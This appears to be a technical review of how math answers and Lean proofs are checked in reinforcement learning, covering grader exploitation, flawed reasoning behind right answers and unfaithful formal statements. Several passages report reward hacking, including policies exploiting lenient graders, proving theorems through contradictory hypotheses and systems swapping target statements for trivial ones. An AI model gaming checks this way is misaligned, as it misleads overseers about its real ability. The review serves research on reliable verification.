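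A fixed set of responses comes from other models, so auditing a grader on it reveals little about how the grader handles text those models rarely produce. Suppose, for illustration, that one response in 100,000 is of a meaningless kind that the grader always accepts. An audit of 8,000 responses would probably include none. In this experiment, each batch had 1,024 problems with eight responses each, so the policy wrote about 3.7 million responses in 450 iterations. The meaningless kind would have appeared about 37 times even if training had not encouraged it, and training does encourage any response the grader accepts.

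Accurate graders can still make good rewards. The highest-scoring grader in the audit showed no sign of exploitation in training, and it raised the Skywork-OR1 result to 60.6. Another grader, which outputs its verdict without any written reasoning, kept the reward within 0.004 of GPT-4o's rating throughout. However, a training run with no sign of exploitation does not prove that a grader is safe. Adversarial answers exposed serious weaknesses in the original 1.5-billion-parameter grader, and the researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to find them.

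Ordinary mistakes can also become harder to catch as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but 17% of a stronger model's.

### Custom checkers for open problems

An unsolved problem has no reference answer. HorizonMath, with 101 problems, and FrontierMath: Open Problems, with 50, therefore use problems whose solution is a concrete object, such as a graph, a polynomial or an algorithm, that is hard to find but easy for a computer to test. For example, if a problem asks for a graph with certain properties, a program can check whether a proposed graph has them without a known solution to compare it with.

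This removes the risk of a wrong answer key, but the result depends on code written for each problem or type of problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the difficulties while arguing for their own Lean benchmark. FrontierMath: Open Problems has a separate checking program for each problem. In July 2026 its maintainers removed two problems because their programs could not recognize correct solutions reliably enough. Some of the programs also accept strong numerical evidence without a full proof.

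A model could also pass HorizonMath's numerical test of formulas by copying the known digits into its answer, or by having the computer approximate the value when the formula runs. HorizonMath therefore adds a language model to reject such submissions, but that model can make the same kinds of errors as any other model grader.

Checks of this kind can confirm that an object has the required properties, but they cannot show that no such object exists. FrontierMath: Open Problems estimates that 10–40% of its problems have no solution of the required form. A policy training on one of these would receive 0 for every response, even if it correctly concluded that the task was impossible. Most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement, which this format cannot check.

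### Why rules reject too much and graders accept too much

A rule-based checker accepts an answer only if one of its tests finds a match, so every form of a correct answer that the programmer did not anticipate becomes a false negative. False positives are much rarer because a test has to match two expressions that differ in value. This can happen when a test is too loose, as with the off-by-one answers, but such a flaw usually affects only certain answers, and a programmer can fix it by changing a setting.

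A model grader has no such default and gives a verdict on any text, including kinds absent from its training. Without a reference answer, it must also distinguish correct solutions from ones that only look correct, which is harder on more difficult problems. Huang and colleagues suggest that model graders can also be fooled because most write out some reasoning before giving a verdict, and wording in the response can influence that reasoning. The graders in their study that skip this step were much harder to fool. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, since those graders were also trained differently.

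Neither tendency holds everywhere. On datasets that included deliberately corrupted answers, one model grader in Gupta and Joshi's survey accepted only 2.0% of the wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. The grader that Cai and colleagues tested accepted many wrong answers and also rejected more correct ones than the rules did. Small graders can also reject obvious matches after reasoning about them. The original 1.5-billion-parameter grader, used alone, had a recall of 0.72 to 0.78, while the Hugging Face rules reached 0.88 to 0.95 on the same responses. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends on what a checker tests and who built it, rather than on whether it is a program or a model.

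A policy can adapt to false negatives as well as exploit false positives. If a checker rejects correct answers written in unfamiliar forms, the policy can learn to use forms that the checker accepts. This raises its reward without making it better at mathematics, but the rewarded answers are still correct.

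## Studies of the reasoning behind accepted answers

Several groups have examined the reasoning behind correct answers, partly by hand and partly with language models as judges. The proportions they measured can replace the invented ones in the earlier Bayesian example, but their results conflict on whether training on answers improves the reasoning.

### Six ways to reach a right answer by flawed reasoning

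In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, for 200 steps of PPO. The reward depended only on the final answer, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The trained model answered 170 questions, mostly from mathematics competitions, four times each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of error types from the responses. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then refined the list and classified the flawed solutions by hand.

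| Type | What goes wrong | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | A step needs a condition that the response never checks, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method happens to give the right number, as when canceling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | The response tests a few cases and declares a general rule | 21 |
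| Miracle steps | After confused or invalid steps, the right result appears with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | The response assumes something unproven that turns out to be true, such as that the largest triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | An error does not affect the quantity asked for, such as a wrong sign when the question asks for an absolute value | 15 |

Some of these flaws are much worse than others. A reader can often repair a missing check for zero in one line, but a miracle step is worse because it contains no argument to repair.

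One of the problems defines a process that reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units, then reflects it in the y-axis. A point goes through the process six times and ends at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. Each run turns (x, y) into (−x, 2 − y), so a second run restores the original point. Six runs therefore return any point to where it began, so the answer is (−7, −1).

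The model tried to undo the process one operation at a time, but it counted each undone operation as a whole run. Its six steps back were

(7, −1), (7, −3), (7, 3), (−7, 3), (−7, 1), (−7, −1)

These undo only two runs. The answer is right because two runs and six runs both return a point to its start, a fact the response never mentions. If the problem had used five runs, the same method would have given (−7, 1) instead of the correct (7, 3).

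In the human labels that Mang and colleagues collected to test an automatic judge, 152 of this model's 403 right answers (38%) had flawed reasoning.

### Right answers without any reasoning

To investigate where the answers in solutions with miracle steps came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer immediately, without reasoning, and used a search procedure to list 64 highly probable answers to each problem. The correct answer was on the list for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the dataset. It was on the list for 83% of problems where the model had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types of flaw.

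AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time, far less often than the model's attempts did. The model therefore had some information about the answer before it wrote any reasoning. Mang and colleagues think it had probably memorized some answers from its original training text. It could then write a remembered answer even after failing to reconstruct a derivation.

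The paper acknowledges that the link between miracle steps and memorization is only a correlation. Some of the listed candidates could instead come from a rough estimate of the answer's size. For example, the list for a problem whose answer is 809 included 807, 808 and 810. The comparison between 83% and 63% probably rests on few cases, since the annotators found only 21 miracle steps.

Larger models make similar errors. Mang and colleagues collected 32 problems that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with a valid derivation. Annotators then read one response to each problem from each of four commercial models, as available in September 2025.

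| Model | Right answers | Flawed reasoning among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

The researchers chose problems where flawed reasoning can easily lead to the right answer, so these are not general error rates. In one geometry problem, four corners of two rectangles lie on a single line, and every model overlooked some of the orders in which the corners could appear. The figure for o4-mini may also be too high, because the model often left out steps, which made its reasoning hard to assess.

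### Rewarding the derivation with a marking scheme

To reduce these errors, Mang and colleagues replaced the answer reward with a model grader that reads the whole solution. Gemini wrote a ten-point rubric for each of about 9,000 training problems. The rubrics target the six flaws, for example by requiring an explicit link between consecutive steps. Gemini then used them to mark sample solutions, and the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce its marks. The rest of the training setup stayed the same.

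Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N responses has the right answer. Verified Pass@N also requires Gemini to judge the reasoning in such a response to be valid. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Verified Pass@1024 was 26.7% (about 8 problems) with the answer reward and 62.6% (about 19) with the rubric reward. The model trained with the rubric reward also found right answers to more problems, raising ordinary Pass@1024 from 57.9% to 83.9%.

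Verified Pass@1024 measures whether a model can produce a valid solution at least once in 1,024 attempts, not how often its right answers have valid reasoning behind them. In the human labels, that frequency changed much less than Verified Pass@1024 did. The reasoning was flawed in 153 of 457 right answers (33%) with the rubric reward, compared with 38% with the answer reward.

The kind of flaw changed more. By Gemini's classification, miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, while errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. On the reflection problem, the rubric-trained model correctly worked out that two runs cancel and derived the answer from that, then made an arithmetic error while double-checking. Its response counts as flawed, like the earlier one, though its reasoning is far better. These counts exclude responses that Gemini gave full marks, so they miss any miracle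 steps the rubrics failed to penalize.

Gemini both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which could have favored the model trained with those rubrics. The human labels suggest that neither model gained much of an advantage, because Gemini was about equally strict with both. Its verdicts do overstate how often reasoning is flawed, since it wrongly flagged 93 of the 555 valid solutions and missed only 9 of the 304 flawed ones.

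Of the responses that the rubric grader scored ten out of ten, 17.6% were still flawed. Mang and colleagues also could not separate the effect of the rubrics from that of having a strong model as the teacher.

### An argument that answer rewards favor valid reasoning

According to Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, rewarding answers alone already pushes a policy toward valid reasoning. Suppose that valid reasoning reaches the right answer with probability a, invalid reasoning reaches it with probability b, and a is greater than b. Let p be the share of responses with valid reasoning. The reward is 1 for a right answer, so the mean reward is

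m = p·a + (1 − p)·b

In a large GRPO group, the average advantage before scaling is

valid reasoning: a − m = (1 − p)(a − b)

invalid reasoning: b − m = −p(a − b)

Suppose a checker accepts a fraction a of responses with valid reasoning and a fraction b of those with invalid reasoning, and a fraction p of all responses have valid reasoning. Whenever a exceeds b, responses with valid reasoning earn more than the mean reward on average, and those with invalid reasoning earn less. If a = 0.9, b = 0.2 and p = 0.3, the mean reward is 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41, so the average differences from the mean are +0.49 for valid reasoning and −0.21 for invalid reasoning. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.49, gives +1.00 and −0.43. On average, the update therefore makes valid reasoning more likely, even though the checker doesn't evaluate the reasoning.

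Training scores each response individually, though, so it still makes a flawed response more likely when the checker accepts it. Every accepted response gets 1 − 0.41 = +0.59 before scaling, whether its reasoning is valid or flawed. The average for responses with invalid reasoning is negative only because 80% of them end in a wrong answer and get −0.41.

The advantage of valid reasoning also shrinks as b approaches a. With a and p unchanged:

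| b | Mean reward | Valid reasoning | Invalid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.41 | +0.49 | −0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | +0.28 | −0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | +0.07 | −0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.935 | −0.035 | +0.015 |

A memorized answer raises b because the policy can write it after any derivation. Yes-or-no questions also raise b. If the stored answer is wrong, a valid derivation almost never earns the reward, and the signs reverse. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a may not always exceed b, and that training could then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

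Even when a is well above b, the average for invalid reasoning can hide a successful shortcut. Suppose that, in the first row of the table, a seventh of the invalid responses use a shortcut that always gives the right answer to this problem, and the rest are right about 7% of the time. Then b is still 0.2 and the theorem still applies, but responses that use the shortcut average +0.59, compared with +0.49 for valid reasoning.

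The theorem concerns the share of valid reasoning among all responses, which can rise even if the share among accepted responses stays the same. Of every hundred responses in the example, the checker accepts 27 with valid reasoning and 14 with invalid reasoning, so 66% of accepted responses (27/41) have valid reasoning before training. If training only moved all the probability from rejected responses to accepted ones, increasing each accepted response's probability by the same factor, valid reasoning would rise from 30% to 66% of all responses but remain at 66% of accepted ones.

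That figure can improve only if what the policy learns on one problem carries over to others. This is plausible because a valid method can earn rewards on many problems, while a coincidence like the one in the reflection problem earns them only occasionally. But the derivation does not establish that this happens, so researchers have to measure it.

### Conflicting measurements during training

Wen and colleagues used CoT-Pass@K, where "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Like Verified Pass@N, this measure counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K responses has both a right answer and valid reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, judged each response three times. The researchers report results under three rules, which require at least one, most or all of the verdicts to be favorable.

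Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another team had made from it by RLVR. Earlier work had found that models like Qwen2.5-32B catch up with their trained versions on ordinary Pass@K when K is large, and some researchers concluded that training only makes a model's existing solutions more frequent. When Wen and colleagues also required valid reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every K up to 1,024. Many of the starting model's correct answers came from faulty reasoning. In one case, it assumed that a rhombus was a square and still got the correct answer, 480.

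The results on other problem sets were weaker. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the starting model already solved most problems within a few attempts, so training made less difference. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the trained model was no better.

These results depend heavily on the judge, especially when K is large. Suppose the judge wrongly approves 5% of flawed solutions, and a model writes 50 flawed solutions with the right answer to one problem. If the errors are independent, the chance that the judge approves at least one is 92%. Requiring three favorable verdicts from the same judge reduces this risk, but less than using three separate judges would, because one model is likely to repeat its mistake on the same text.

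Leniency in the judge is unlikely to explain the trained model's lead, because it would probably have helped the starting model, which had more flawed solutions that could be wrongly accepted. A judge that was too strict might explain some of the lead. The judge's instructions list missing steps as an error, so it may have rejected sound but brief solutions, which could be more common before training. Wen and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand, but not the full set.

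They also repeated the DAPO training and tracked the share of correct answers that had valid reasoning. This share rose slowly throughout training, on both easy and hard training questions. After 180 steps, the model answered most easy questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found no such rise. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-Math and used Qwen3-32B to judge the reasoning. Accuracy rose steadily, while the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%. Using the same judge, they had found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the right answers from three existing models.

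A constant share does not contradict the theorem, because simple reweighting of accepted responses would produce one, but it does conflict with the rise that Wen and colleagues measured. Both teams trained Qwen2.5 models, but of different sizes, and they used different judges with different instructions. Judges vary a lot on this task. Ding and colleagues found that many were too critical and treated trivial flaws, such as an unsimplified fraction, as errors.

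How each team averaged its results may also matter. In a separate analysis, Ding and colleagues found that flaws were most common on problems that the model rarely solved. As training continues, the policy begins to solve harder problems, where its reasoning is more often flawed. The flawed share of all correct answers could then stay at 30% even if reasoning on each problem improved. Wen and colleagues computed the share for each problem before averaging and reported easy and hard questions separately, which would make such an improvement easier to see. These differences could account for the conflict, but confirming this would require running the same judge on both sets of responses.

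Smaller studies add little so far. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) reports valid reasoning in 56% of responses to 45 grade-school questions before training and 40% after training that rewarded correct answers, but its results table contradicts its abstract on which reward produces the most valid reasoning.

Ding and colleagues also tested reducing the reward for correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. When these answers received the same reward as wrong ones, the policy improved more slowly at first but did better later. They concluded that flawed solutions are useful early in training, when the policy can rarely produce a sound one, and harmful later.

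FAPO gives a reward of 1 to a right answer with sound reasoning, 0 to a right answer with flawed reasoning and −1 to a wrong answer. Suppose a group of eight contains two flawed right answers and six wrong ones. The mean reward is −0.75, so the flawed answers score above it and become more likely. If a later group has five sound answers, one flawed and two wrong, the mean is 0.375 and the flawed answer becomes less likely. With this reward, the share of flawed answers fell during training and accuracy on AIME improved. The method depends on a 4-billion-parameter grader trained on Qwen3-32B's labels, so the grader may have learned that model's mistakes.

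### Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

A policy could also write reasoning that has little to do with how it arrives at the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces two measures to detect this.

They compute the causal importance of reasoning by cutting the reasoning short. Suppose it has T tokens. After the first k tokens, they compute the probability that the model assigns to the answer it eventually gave, then compare this with the probability after all T tokens. The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. The score is the average over every cutting point:

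causal importance = (1/T) × [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

If the model's answer is effectively fixed before it starts reasoning, every term is close to zero. A long check at the end of a solution also lowers the score, even if the earlier steps were essential, because the answer is already fixed by then.

The researchers use an outside model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to measure whether reasoning is sufficient. They delete the final answer from the reasoning and have the model work it out from the rest twice, once with the original question and once without. The score is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because reasoning can omit steps and still point to an answer, so a low score is strong evidence that the reasoning is vague.

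Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, whose tasks range from geometry to small sudoku puzzles. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On a task that applies a series of operations to a table of numbers, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate tables. On a geometry task, the model wrote out slopes and line equations, and both measures rose.

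Sufficiency and causal importance both increased reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. With smaller accuracy gains, they often fell. Across all tasks, larger accuracy gains went with larger gains in sufficiency but had no significant relationship with causal importance.

The researchers suspected that the model did not need written reasoning for many of these tasks, so they trained it again to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, direct answering did about as well, with final accuracy about 5 points higher on average. On the other tasks, training with reasoning beat direct answering by an average of 18 points. This supports the idea that an answer reward does little to shape reasoning the policy does not need.

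Two changes to training helped. On eight tasks that had ended with very low scores, the researchers trained the model before RLVR to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini. With 64 examples, causal importance reached about 0.4 and sufficiency about 0.65 by the end of RLVR. Without examples, both ended below 0.1. In other experiments, they added one of the two measures to the reward. Both measures generally improved, and accuracy stayed about the same.

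Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. The flawed solution to the reflection problem could score well on both, because its answer comes from the listed points and a reader could recover it from them. A valid derivation would have low causal importance if the model had already memorized the answer. The declines Yu and colleagues report are therefore compatible with the improvement Wen and colleagues found. The tasks and model sizes also differed. Many of the ReasoningGym tasks are puzzles that a 3-billion-parameter model can learn to answer directly, which is much harder with AIME problems.

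### Graders of whole natural-language proofs

Many problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to compare, so training on them requires a checker that reads the proof. Shao and colleagues used their proof grader, which scores a proof 1, 0.5 or 0, to reward a model that writes proofs in ordinary language. They had noticed that when this model wrote and assessed a proof in one response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the separate grader easily found errors. They therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof's score and 24% on the accuracy of the model's self-assessment.

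As the model improved, its errors became harder to find and experts took longer to label its proofs, so Shao and colleagues automated the labeling. The grader analyzed each new proof several times, and further model runs checked whether the errors it reported were real. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or 1 if no analysis found a genuine error. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with those of experts.

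On the hardest problems, the final model, DeepSeekMath-V2, both wrote and graded the proofs. It started with 64 candidate proofs and analyzed each one 64 times. It then rewrote the best candidates in response to its criticisms, stopping when a proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds. Human experts graded the highest-scoring proofs. They found complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and awarded 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. Every problem the model fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 analyses.

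Such a pass certifies that one trained model analyzed the proof 64 times and reported no errors. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of catching a particular flaw, all 64 miss it about once in 800 times. If the chance is 1%, all 64 miss it 53% of the time. More analyses cannot reveal an error that the model never detects. Searching for proofs increases the risk of accepting a flawed one, because each round can produce 512 new proofs, and a subtle flaw may pass where an obvious one would not. The experts' marks are good evidence that this rarely happened on these competition problems, but they don't show how reliable the grader is on research mathematics.

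The grader does have one advantage over a proof checker, since it works from the original wording and nobody has to translate the problem into a formal language first.

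## Audits of whether formal statements say what was meant

Translating a problem into Lean can change its meaning without triggering any error. Lean accepts both of these theorems:

```lean
theorem nat_version (n : Nat) : n - (n + 1) = 0 := by
  omega

theorem int_version (n : Int) : n - (n + 1) = -1 := by
  omega
```

`omega` is a Lean procedure for proving facts about whole-number arithmetic. Both theorems are correct. The natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) include no negatives, so Lean defines subtraction on them to stop at zero. Someone who writes `Nat` where the problem needs `Int` can still get a valid proof, but of a different claim.

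### Statements that compile but mean something else

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this mistake in FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 Lean problems. One problem compares two sets. M contains the numbers a² + 1 and N contains the numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The correct answer is that M is a proper subset of N. The formal version does the arithmetic in the natural numbers, which changes N:

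| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5, ordinary subtraction | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| b² − 4b + 5, subtraction that stops at zero | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

M consists of 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. With ordinary subtraction, N contains all of these and also 1. With Lean's natural-number subtraction, N contains neither 1 nor 2, so it is a proper subset of M. The formal statement is still that M is contained in N, which is now false, so a correctly working checker will reject every attempted proof.

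Division causes similar trouble. In another problem, the goal is to find the smallest whole number n such that 1/2 < n/9, and the answer is 5. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 1/2 becomes 0 and n/9 stays 0 until n reaches 9. The smallest n in the formal version is therefore 9.

Every function in Lean must also return a value for every input. Where a textbook leaves an operation undefined, Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, uses a default value. Any real number divided by 0 is 0, and so is the square root of a negative number. As a result, Lean can prove that some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0, by taking x = 0. These defaults don't make Lean inconsistent, because the rule that (a/b) × b = a requires b to be nonzero.

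A different kind of mistake makes a theorem's hypotheses contradict one another. Anything follows from a contradiction, so such a theorem is vacuously true. One FormalMath problem concerns a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms a_d add up to 2ⁿ when d runs over the divisors of n. The task is to prove that n divides a_n. The formal version does not exclude n = 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum is 0, but 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore implies that 0 = 1, and a short proof can derive the conclusion from this without solving the intended problem.

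A problem in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, had the same flaw in a less obvious form. It concerns an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. The formal version expressed "shortest" as the condition that no number smaller than N is a period. But shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period in Lean, and no word could satisfy the hypothesis. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model's proof that derives the contradiction in a few lines and ends there. The kernel correctly accepted this proof. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the statement.

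Translators also leave things out. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that omissions typically make a problem easier, but the effect depends on what is missing:

- A missing conclusion makes the theorem weaker. An Olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and then asks when equality occurs. Several versions of miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 competition problems, include only the inequality.
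- A missing condition on the thing to be found also makes it weaker. An exercise asks for a proof that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing 312. The formal version doesn't require p to be prime, so p = 1 works, with the subgroup that contains only the identity.
- A missing hypothesis makes the theorem stronger, and possibly false. One problem says that 997 points in the plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints between them. An early formal version did not require the points to be distinct, and if all 997 coincide there is only one midpoint.

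A theorem may also remain true without one of its hypotheses. Ammanamanchi and colleagues take their main example of a missing hypothesis from ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate exercises. Given a linear map on a finite-dimensional space V, the exercise asks for a subspace that meets the map's null space only at zero and that the map sends onto its range. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", but the result still holds, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement, and a complement of the null space has both properties. Ammanamanchi and colleagues are therefore mistaken in stating that the result need not hold without the hypothesis. The Lean statement is more general than the exercise, so a proof of it also proves the exercise.

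Sometimes the error is in the original problem, and a faithful translation would reproduce it. One of the 325 problems in ProverBench gives the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by a formula with two variables swapped.

### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to search for such defects and ran them on miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Other teams have copied and edited some of these collections, so the audit covered 13 versions with 10,318 statements in total. It produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 were mechanically confirmed as defects (the body of the paper also gives 399).

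| Type of finding | Count |
|---|---|
| Possible division by zero | 1,518 |
| Possible natural-number subtraction below zero | 796 |
| Function such as a square root used outside its usual domain | 540 |
| Whole-number division that may round | 538 |
| Axiom declared in the problem file | 199 |
| Concrete counterexample to the statement | 79 |

The arithmetic checkers look for risky operations. When one finds a − b in the natural numbers, it tries to prove from the hypotheses that b is at most a. If it can't, it reports a warning, because the subtraction might be cut off at zero. Since the checker looks for a proof instead of a particular phrase, it can use 0 < b to rule out division by zero even if b ≠ 0 isn't listed as a hypothesis.

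A warning therefore means only that the program failed to show that an expression was safe. The counterexample and contradiction checkers give much stronger evidence. The first substitutes small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, and looks for a case where the hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails. The second tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. If either succeeds, the statement is defective.

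Dividing 4,833 by 10,318 does not give an error rate, because the same problem can appear in several versions and one statement can trigger several warnings. Two of the seven versions of miniF2F contain identical statements, for example, so the total counts each of their 74 findings twice. Many warnings are also false alarms, since the condition that makes an expression safe may be in a definition that the checker doesn't expand. When people labeled 55 warnings from ProverBench, they found that the checker had missed such a condition in 13 cases and that there was none in the other 42. Even in those 42 cases, the default value might not affect whether the theorem is true.

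The count of 398 confirmed defects is not a prevalence estimate either. Half of them are declared axioms, and all 199 of those are in ProverBench. An axiom is a serious defect in a test, since a solver may be able to cite it instead of proving anything, but it is weak evidence of how often translators misstate problems. The confirmed total is also too low because it excludes missing equality cases, which no program of this kind can detect without comparing the Lean code with the original wording.

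A later study that reused ProofNet gives a better indication of how common unfaithful statements are. It had to exclude 31% of the problems because earlier work had found their formal statements faulty.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also measured the effect on test scores. They took 20 problems with confirmed defects, all unprovable as written, and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals, but after the corrections they solved three and two respectively, so the unprovable statements had been lowering their scores. In ProofNet, weakened statements had raised scores, and pass rates fell when the researchers used a version with those statements repaired. A benchmark with both kinds of defect could produce a plausible overall score even if many individual results were wrong.

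The two kinds of defect would not cancel out in training. The policy learns nothing from an unprovable statement, but when a statement's hypotheses are contradictory, it is rewarded for finding the contradiction. The same approach works on every problem with contradictory hypotheses, so a policy that meets enough of them could learn to look for contradictions before attempting the mathematics.

### Using proofs to compare statements

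Developers of provers need far more formal statements than people can write, so they rely on autoformalization, the automatic translation of informal mathematics into a language such as Lean. If a translation compiles in Lean, it is well formed and any accompanying proof works, but it may not mean the same thing as the original. Several groups have tried to automate the check for faithfulness.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ShadowBench*, compare a new translation with one that experts have approved. They break the approved theorem into simpler theorems called shadows. Each shadow follows from the approved theorem, and together they imply it. For the triangle problem, one shadow could be the inequality and another the condition for equality. A new translation passes if it compiles and meets two conditions:

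- Forward check: the translation implies every shadow.
- Backward check: the shadows together imply the translation.

The miniF2F version of the triangle problem would fail the forward check because the inequality alone does not imply the condition for equality. A translation that added an unrelated claim would fail the backward check.

The test checks logical equivalence using short proofs that the researchers fix in advance for each check. Without that restriction it would be useless, because any two proven theorems are equivalent, since each is true whether or not one assumes the other. Lean could "derive" the triangle theorem from 2 + 2 = 4 by ignoring the premise and repeating the triangle proof. In 77.1% of cases, the prepared proof is a single command that works because the goal follows directly from the form of the statement or from a library fact. A trivial statement doesn't have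 the right form, so the prepared proof fails.

Only comparison with human judgment can therefore show whether the test tracks meaning. Two mathematicians judged the compiled translations from six system configurations, and the test's verdicts matched theirs 98.8% of the time. All three disagreements were translations that the mathematicians accepted but the test rejected because of unexpected names for supporting definitions.

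ShadowBench contains 178 problems at postgraduate or research level, and systems have to produce both the statement and its proof. The best system combined Claude Opus 4.8 with tools for searching Lean's library and compiling drafts. It produced code that compiled for 110 problems, but only 20 of these translations passed both checks:

| Result for the 110 compiled translations | Number |
|---|---|
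| Passed both checks | 20 |
| Passed only the backward check (weaker than intended) | 20 |
| Passed only the forward check (stronger than intended) | 5 |
| Passed neither | 65 |

By this test, 82% of the machine-checked proofs proved the wrong theorem. The mathematicians judged six other systems but not this one, so some of the 90 failures could be naming problems, though these were rare in the other systems' outputs.

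An early version of the benchmark was used in a public competition, where the 27 participating teams had an average compile rate of 61.6%. In many of the submissions with low alignment scores, the team's system had replaced the target statement with a trivial one and proved that instead. A policy rewarded only for code that compiles could learn to do the same.

Unfaithful translations were much less common on easier material. When Han and colleagues applied the method to the 69% of ProofNet problems they kept, the compile rate exceeded the pass rate by only 2.1 percentage points on average. Those exercises are shorter, most have a single conclusion, and models may have seen many of them before.

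The method also needs a trustworthy reference statement for every problem. Five mathematicians reviewed ShadowBench's reference statements, but the team still had to withdraw a topology problem after finding an error in its reference. Checking takes little effort once the reference exists, but someone must first establish what the problem means.

### Using models to judge translations

A model grader can check whether a Lean statement matches the informal problem without needing a reference. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried this on 92 problems with known labels, asking about six types of error in each. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its error reports were correct. These reports could help a human reviewer decide where to look, but using them as an automatic filter would discard many good statements.

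Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, examined what such graders miss. Their test, FaithAlign, has 460 pairs of informal and formal statements, each with the definitions and conventions needed to interpret it. The grader must link each phrase of the informal statement to the Lean code that expresses it and mark each link as faithful or not. Four experts spent about eight person-months making 4,982 such links by hand.

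A short statement can depend on conventions set out many pages earlier. In one linear algebra textbook, the letter F stands for either the real or the complex numbers, so a theorem about a space over F covers both. ProofNet's formal version of one such theorem covers only complex spaces. A reader who saw only the sentence being translated could not tell that the real case was missing.

GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, judged whether a translation was faithful overall with 93.1% accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful pairs. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective translations, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. Anyone who used it to repair translations would often fix one error and leave another.

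A model with 93.1% accuracy can still accept many unfaithful statements when most translations are unfaithful. If it were equally accurate on faithful and unfaithful statements, then of the 110 compiled translations from ShadowBench, it would accept about 19 of the 20 faithful ones and 6 of the 90 unfaithful ones. About a quarter of the statements it accepted would be unfaithful. Its real performance there could be lower, since a panel of three slightly older models accepted fewer than a tenth of the faithful translations in ShadowBench, and most of what the panel accepted was unfaithful.

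Feng and colleagues also tested whether models detect ambiguous statements. They removed the surrounding context from 146 pairs, which left 85 with no definite answer. Astra classified only 28.2% of these as undecidable. It almost always judged both readings correctly when given context for them, so its difficulty was in detecting that the answer depended on missing information. This is a serious weakness in a grader of training problems, because people often leave conventions unstated when they write problems.

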